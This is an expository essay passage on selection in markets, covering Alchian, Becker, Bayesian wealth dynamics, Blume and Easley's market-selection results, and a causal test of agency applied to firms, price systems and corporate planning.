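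Alchian imagined travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has the stations can predict that the travellers who get far will be on it, even though none of them knew where the stations were. If someone moved the stations to another road, the economist would predict that road instead.

A firm only needs positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits. If every firm in an industry uses a mediocre method, they can all survive. Alchian gave large roles to imitation and to trial and error, and didn't think firms really act at random.

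Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) reaches a similar conclusion about shoppers without relying on selection. Suppose shoppers with $100 each choose at random among all the ways to spend it on bread and milk. On average, they spend half on each. If a loaf costs $5, they buy 10 loaves on average, and if the price doubles, they buy 5. Demand falls as the price rises because people can afford less, even though nobody is trying to save money. Ladley describes this as the market creating rationality at the level of the system. But no shoppers disappear or multiply, so Becker's result isn't evidence of an evolutionary process.

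Alchian's argument is about survival, but a full selection process also needs copying. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that corporations vary and undergo selection but don't replicate, since a new division or subsidiary may share none of the traits that made its parent company successful. As evidence, the essay cites the large differences in efficiency that persist between firms for a long time. If firms did replicate, the descendants of the best firm should have taken over.

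This objection doesn't show that firms can't evolve, because Godfrey-Smith's conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents more than chance would predict. But weak resemblance makes evolution slow. If new firms inherit only a tenth of their parents' advantage, the transmission term of the Price equation cancels nine-tenths of the gain from selection. Selection among investors doesn't have this problem, because a trader who makes a profit can reinvest it using exactly the same strategy.

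### Wealth shares and Bayes' theorem

In a simple betting market, shares of wealth change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' theorem. Suppose two equally rich traders give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and each bets all their wealth in proportion to their beliefs. The first puts 60% on the event and 40% against it, while the second puts half on each side.

Since 55% of all the money is on the event, those who backed it get back their stakes divided by 0.55 if it occurs. The first trader's share of total wealth is then

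$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.5}=0.545,$$

and the second's is 0.455. In general, if trader $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the wealth and gave probability $q_i(e)$ to what actually happened, the new share is

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,q_i(e)}{\sum_j w_j\,q_j(e)}.$$

This is Bayes' theorem with wealth shares in place of prior probabilities. It is also the replicator equation, with the probability a trader gave to the actual outcome as fitness. The market odds imply a probability of 0.55 before the event and 0.555 afterwards. Someone who initially thought the two traders equally likely to be right and updated by Bayes' theorem would get the same probabilities. The market's probability can change in this way even if neither trader learns anything.

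If the event keeps recurring and its true probability is 0.6, the first trader's wealth grows relative to the second's by an average of

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}\approx0.020$$

per round on a logarithmic scale, or about 2%. It takes around 228 rounds for the first trader to go from half the wealth to 99% of it. If the true probability is 0.8, the first trader wins sooner, but the market's probability approaches 0.6 and stops there, because nobody bets on 0.8.

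A trader with accurate beliefs can still lose by betting badly. Suppose the first trader correctly believes that the event has a probability of 0.6 but stakes 90% of their wealth on it and 10% against it. The second trader, who still bets half on each side, now wins in the long run, because the first trader's wealth relative to the second's shrinks by about a quarter in a typical round.

### When markets favor accurate beliefs

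In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley study markets in which traders choose for themselves how much to save and what to bet on. They assume that each trader maximizes expected utility over time and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. They distinguish *complete* markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event, from incomplete ones.

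In complete markets, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in the long run. Only beliefs and patience do. If the same kind of event recurs independently, with true probabilities $p$, the deciding quantity for trader $i$ is

$$\ln\beta_i-D(p\,\|\,q_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the value the trader places on consumption in the next period relative to this one, and $D$ is the information distance from the truth to the trader's beliefs. Anyone with less than the highest value eventually consumes almost nothing.

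If the two traders are equally patient and the true probability is 0.6, the one who believes 0.6 wins. But patience can outweigh accuracy. If the accurate trader has a $\beta$ of 0.95 and the other has 0.98, the values are −0.051 and −0.040, and the trader with the wrong belief ends up with nearly everything. The market therefore ranks traders by accuracy only when they are equally patient.

Blume and Easley prove this for all Pareto-efficient allocations, which include the equilibria of complete markets. An efficient outcome can therefore leave one trader with almost nothing, as was also possible in the example of the loaves.

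In incomplete markets, traders with accurate beliefs do not necessarily outcompete others, even when everyone is equally patient. For example, a mistaken belief can lead someone to save more, and the extra savings may outweigh the mistake if better-informed traders have no market in which to bet against that belief. This matters in practice because there are many events people cannot bet on.

### The causal test of a firm and of prices

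The price-setting firm in *Discovering Agents* passes the causal test. Suppose each unit costs the firm $20 and it sells $120-2p$ units at a price of $p$ dollars. The most profitable price is $40. If customers become more sensitive to price, so that it sells $120-3p$ units, the most profitable price falls to $30, and a firm that knows about the change will lower its price to match.

To complete the test, an experimenter would pay the firm the same profit whatever price it charged. The firm would then have no reason to change its price when that profit changed. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the price is a decision and profit is the utility. The firm cares about sales only for their effect on profit.

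The price system fails the same test. In the market for bread, the equilibrium price responds to lasting changes in demand. Suppose an experimenter cuts the link between price and excess demand by making buyers want 10 more loaves than bakers offer, whatever the price. The price then rises by 10 every period without end, or falls if the experimenter changes excess demand to −10. Because this response continues even when the price can no longer affect excess demand, the arrow from excess demand to price isn't terminal, and the price isn't a decision.

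Reversing the effect of price on demand leads to the same conclusion. If buyers take a rising price as a sign of shortage and rush to buy, excess demand might be $2p-100$ instead of $100-2p$. At a price of 51, excess demand is 2, so the rule raises the price and widens the gap. An agent that wanted to close the gap would lower the price. The rule behaves like the thermostat that keeps turning on a heater after someone has converted the heater into a cooler.

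As with the thermostat, the answer changes if the system includes the people who design it. An exchange would adapt in a way that the price rule alone does not if its organizers responded to unstable prices by changing the trading format, as Goeree and Lindsay did in the laboratory.

Random traders also fail the test. Becker's shoppers would still buy less bread when it costs more if the bread had no effect on them, and Gode and Sunder's constrained buyers would still never bid above their values if their bids had no consequences. Gjerstad and Shachat are right that this limit is a property of the traders rather than the auction, but obeying a fixed limit isn't enough to make something an agent in the causal sense.

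### The causal test of a population of firms

For a population of firms, the relevant quantity is each method's share of the industry's capital. Suppose method A earns 10% a year, method B earns nothing, and firms reinvest their earnings. The arithmetic is the same as for types A and B, and method A takes 97 years to go from 1% of the capital to 99%. Suppose also that a few new firms keep starting with each method.

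This population passes the causal test for the same reason that the A's and B's did. If a lasting change in technology swaps the two returns, capital gradually shifts to method B, even if no manager changes methods. The process is blind selection as long as new firms' choice of method doesn't depend on how useful they expect it to be.

However, 97 years is far longer than most industries take to adopt a better method. Managers can speed up adoption by copying each other. Suppose that every year each manager looks at one other firm, chosen at random, and adopts its method if it is more profitable. The share of firms without method A is then squared each year, and method A goes from 1% of firms to over 99% in nine years. Copying speeds up retention without making the process less blind, because it doesn't affect which new methods arise.

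### Where planning breaks the blindness

The process stops being blind when managers select methods before trying them. Suppose 1 in 100 possible changes to a factory would improve it. A firm that tries changes at random will succeed in 1% of its trials. Now suppose its engineers use a model to reject 90% of the bad ideas and keep 90% of the good ones. The good ideas that pass make up 0.9% of all proposals and the bad ones that pass make up 9.9%, so about 8% of the changes the firm tries will be improvements. This is coupling in Kronfeldner's sense, but it is far from complete, because the firm still has to find out which changes work.

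Firms can also respond to an announcement. If a government says that a carbon tax will make method A unprofitable in five years, selection by profit and loss alone changes nothing until the tax arrives, but a firm that compares its future costs can switch beforehand. An industry can therefore adapt to an announced change in advance, unlike a population of bacteria, because some of its firms plan.

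People easily underestimate how much planning happens inside firms. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagines a visitor from Mars looking at the Earth through a telescope that shows organizations as green areas and the market transactions between them as red lines. Even in a market economy, the visitor sees mostly green. Companies routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, such as scheduling a fleet of vehicles, mostly without internal markets.

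The essay calls a market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine", because it compares offers but doesn't produce the things on offer. It treats bankruptcy as a slow outer process that corrects faster planning inside firms. Bankruptcy carries little information, since a firm that makes millions of decisions and then fails learns only that together they were unprofitable. But bankruptcy depends on actual results, so a planning department with a mistaken model can't avoid it forever.

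Central direction isn't always planning in this sense. Negishi describes a proposal by the socialist economist Oskar Lange for a planning board that would set prices by trial and error. If such a board raised prices during a shortage and lowered them during a surplus, it would use the same feedback rule as Walras's auctioneer, without first comparing alternatives in a model.

Planning can also weaken the selection that corrects its errors. If every bank relies on the same model of risk, they may all adopt the same lending policy. If the model is wrong, they lose money together, and there are no banks with a different policy to replace them.
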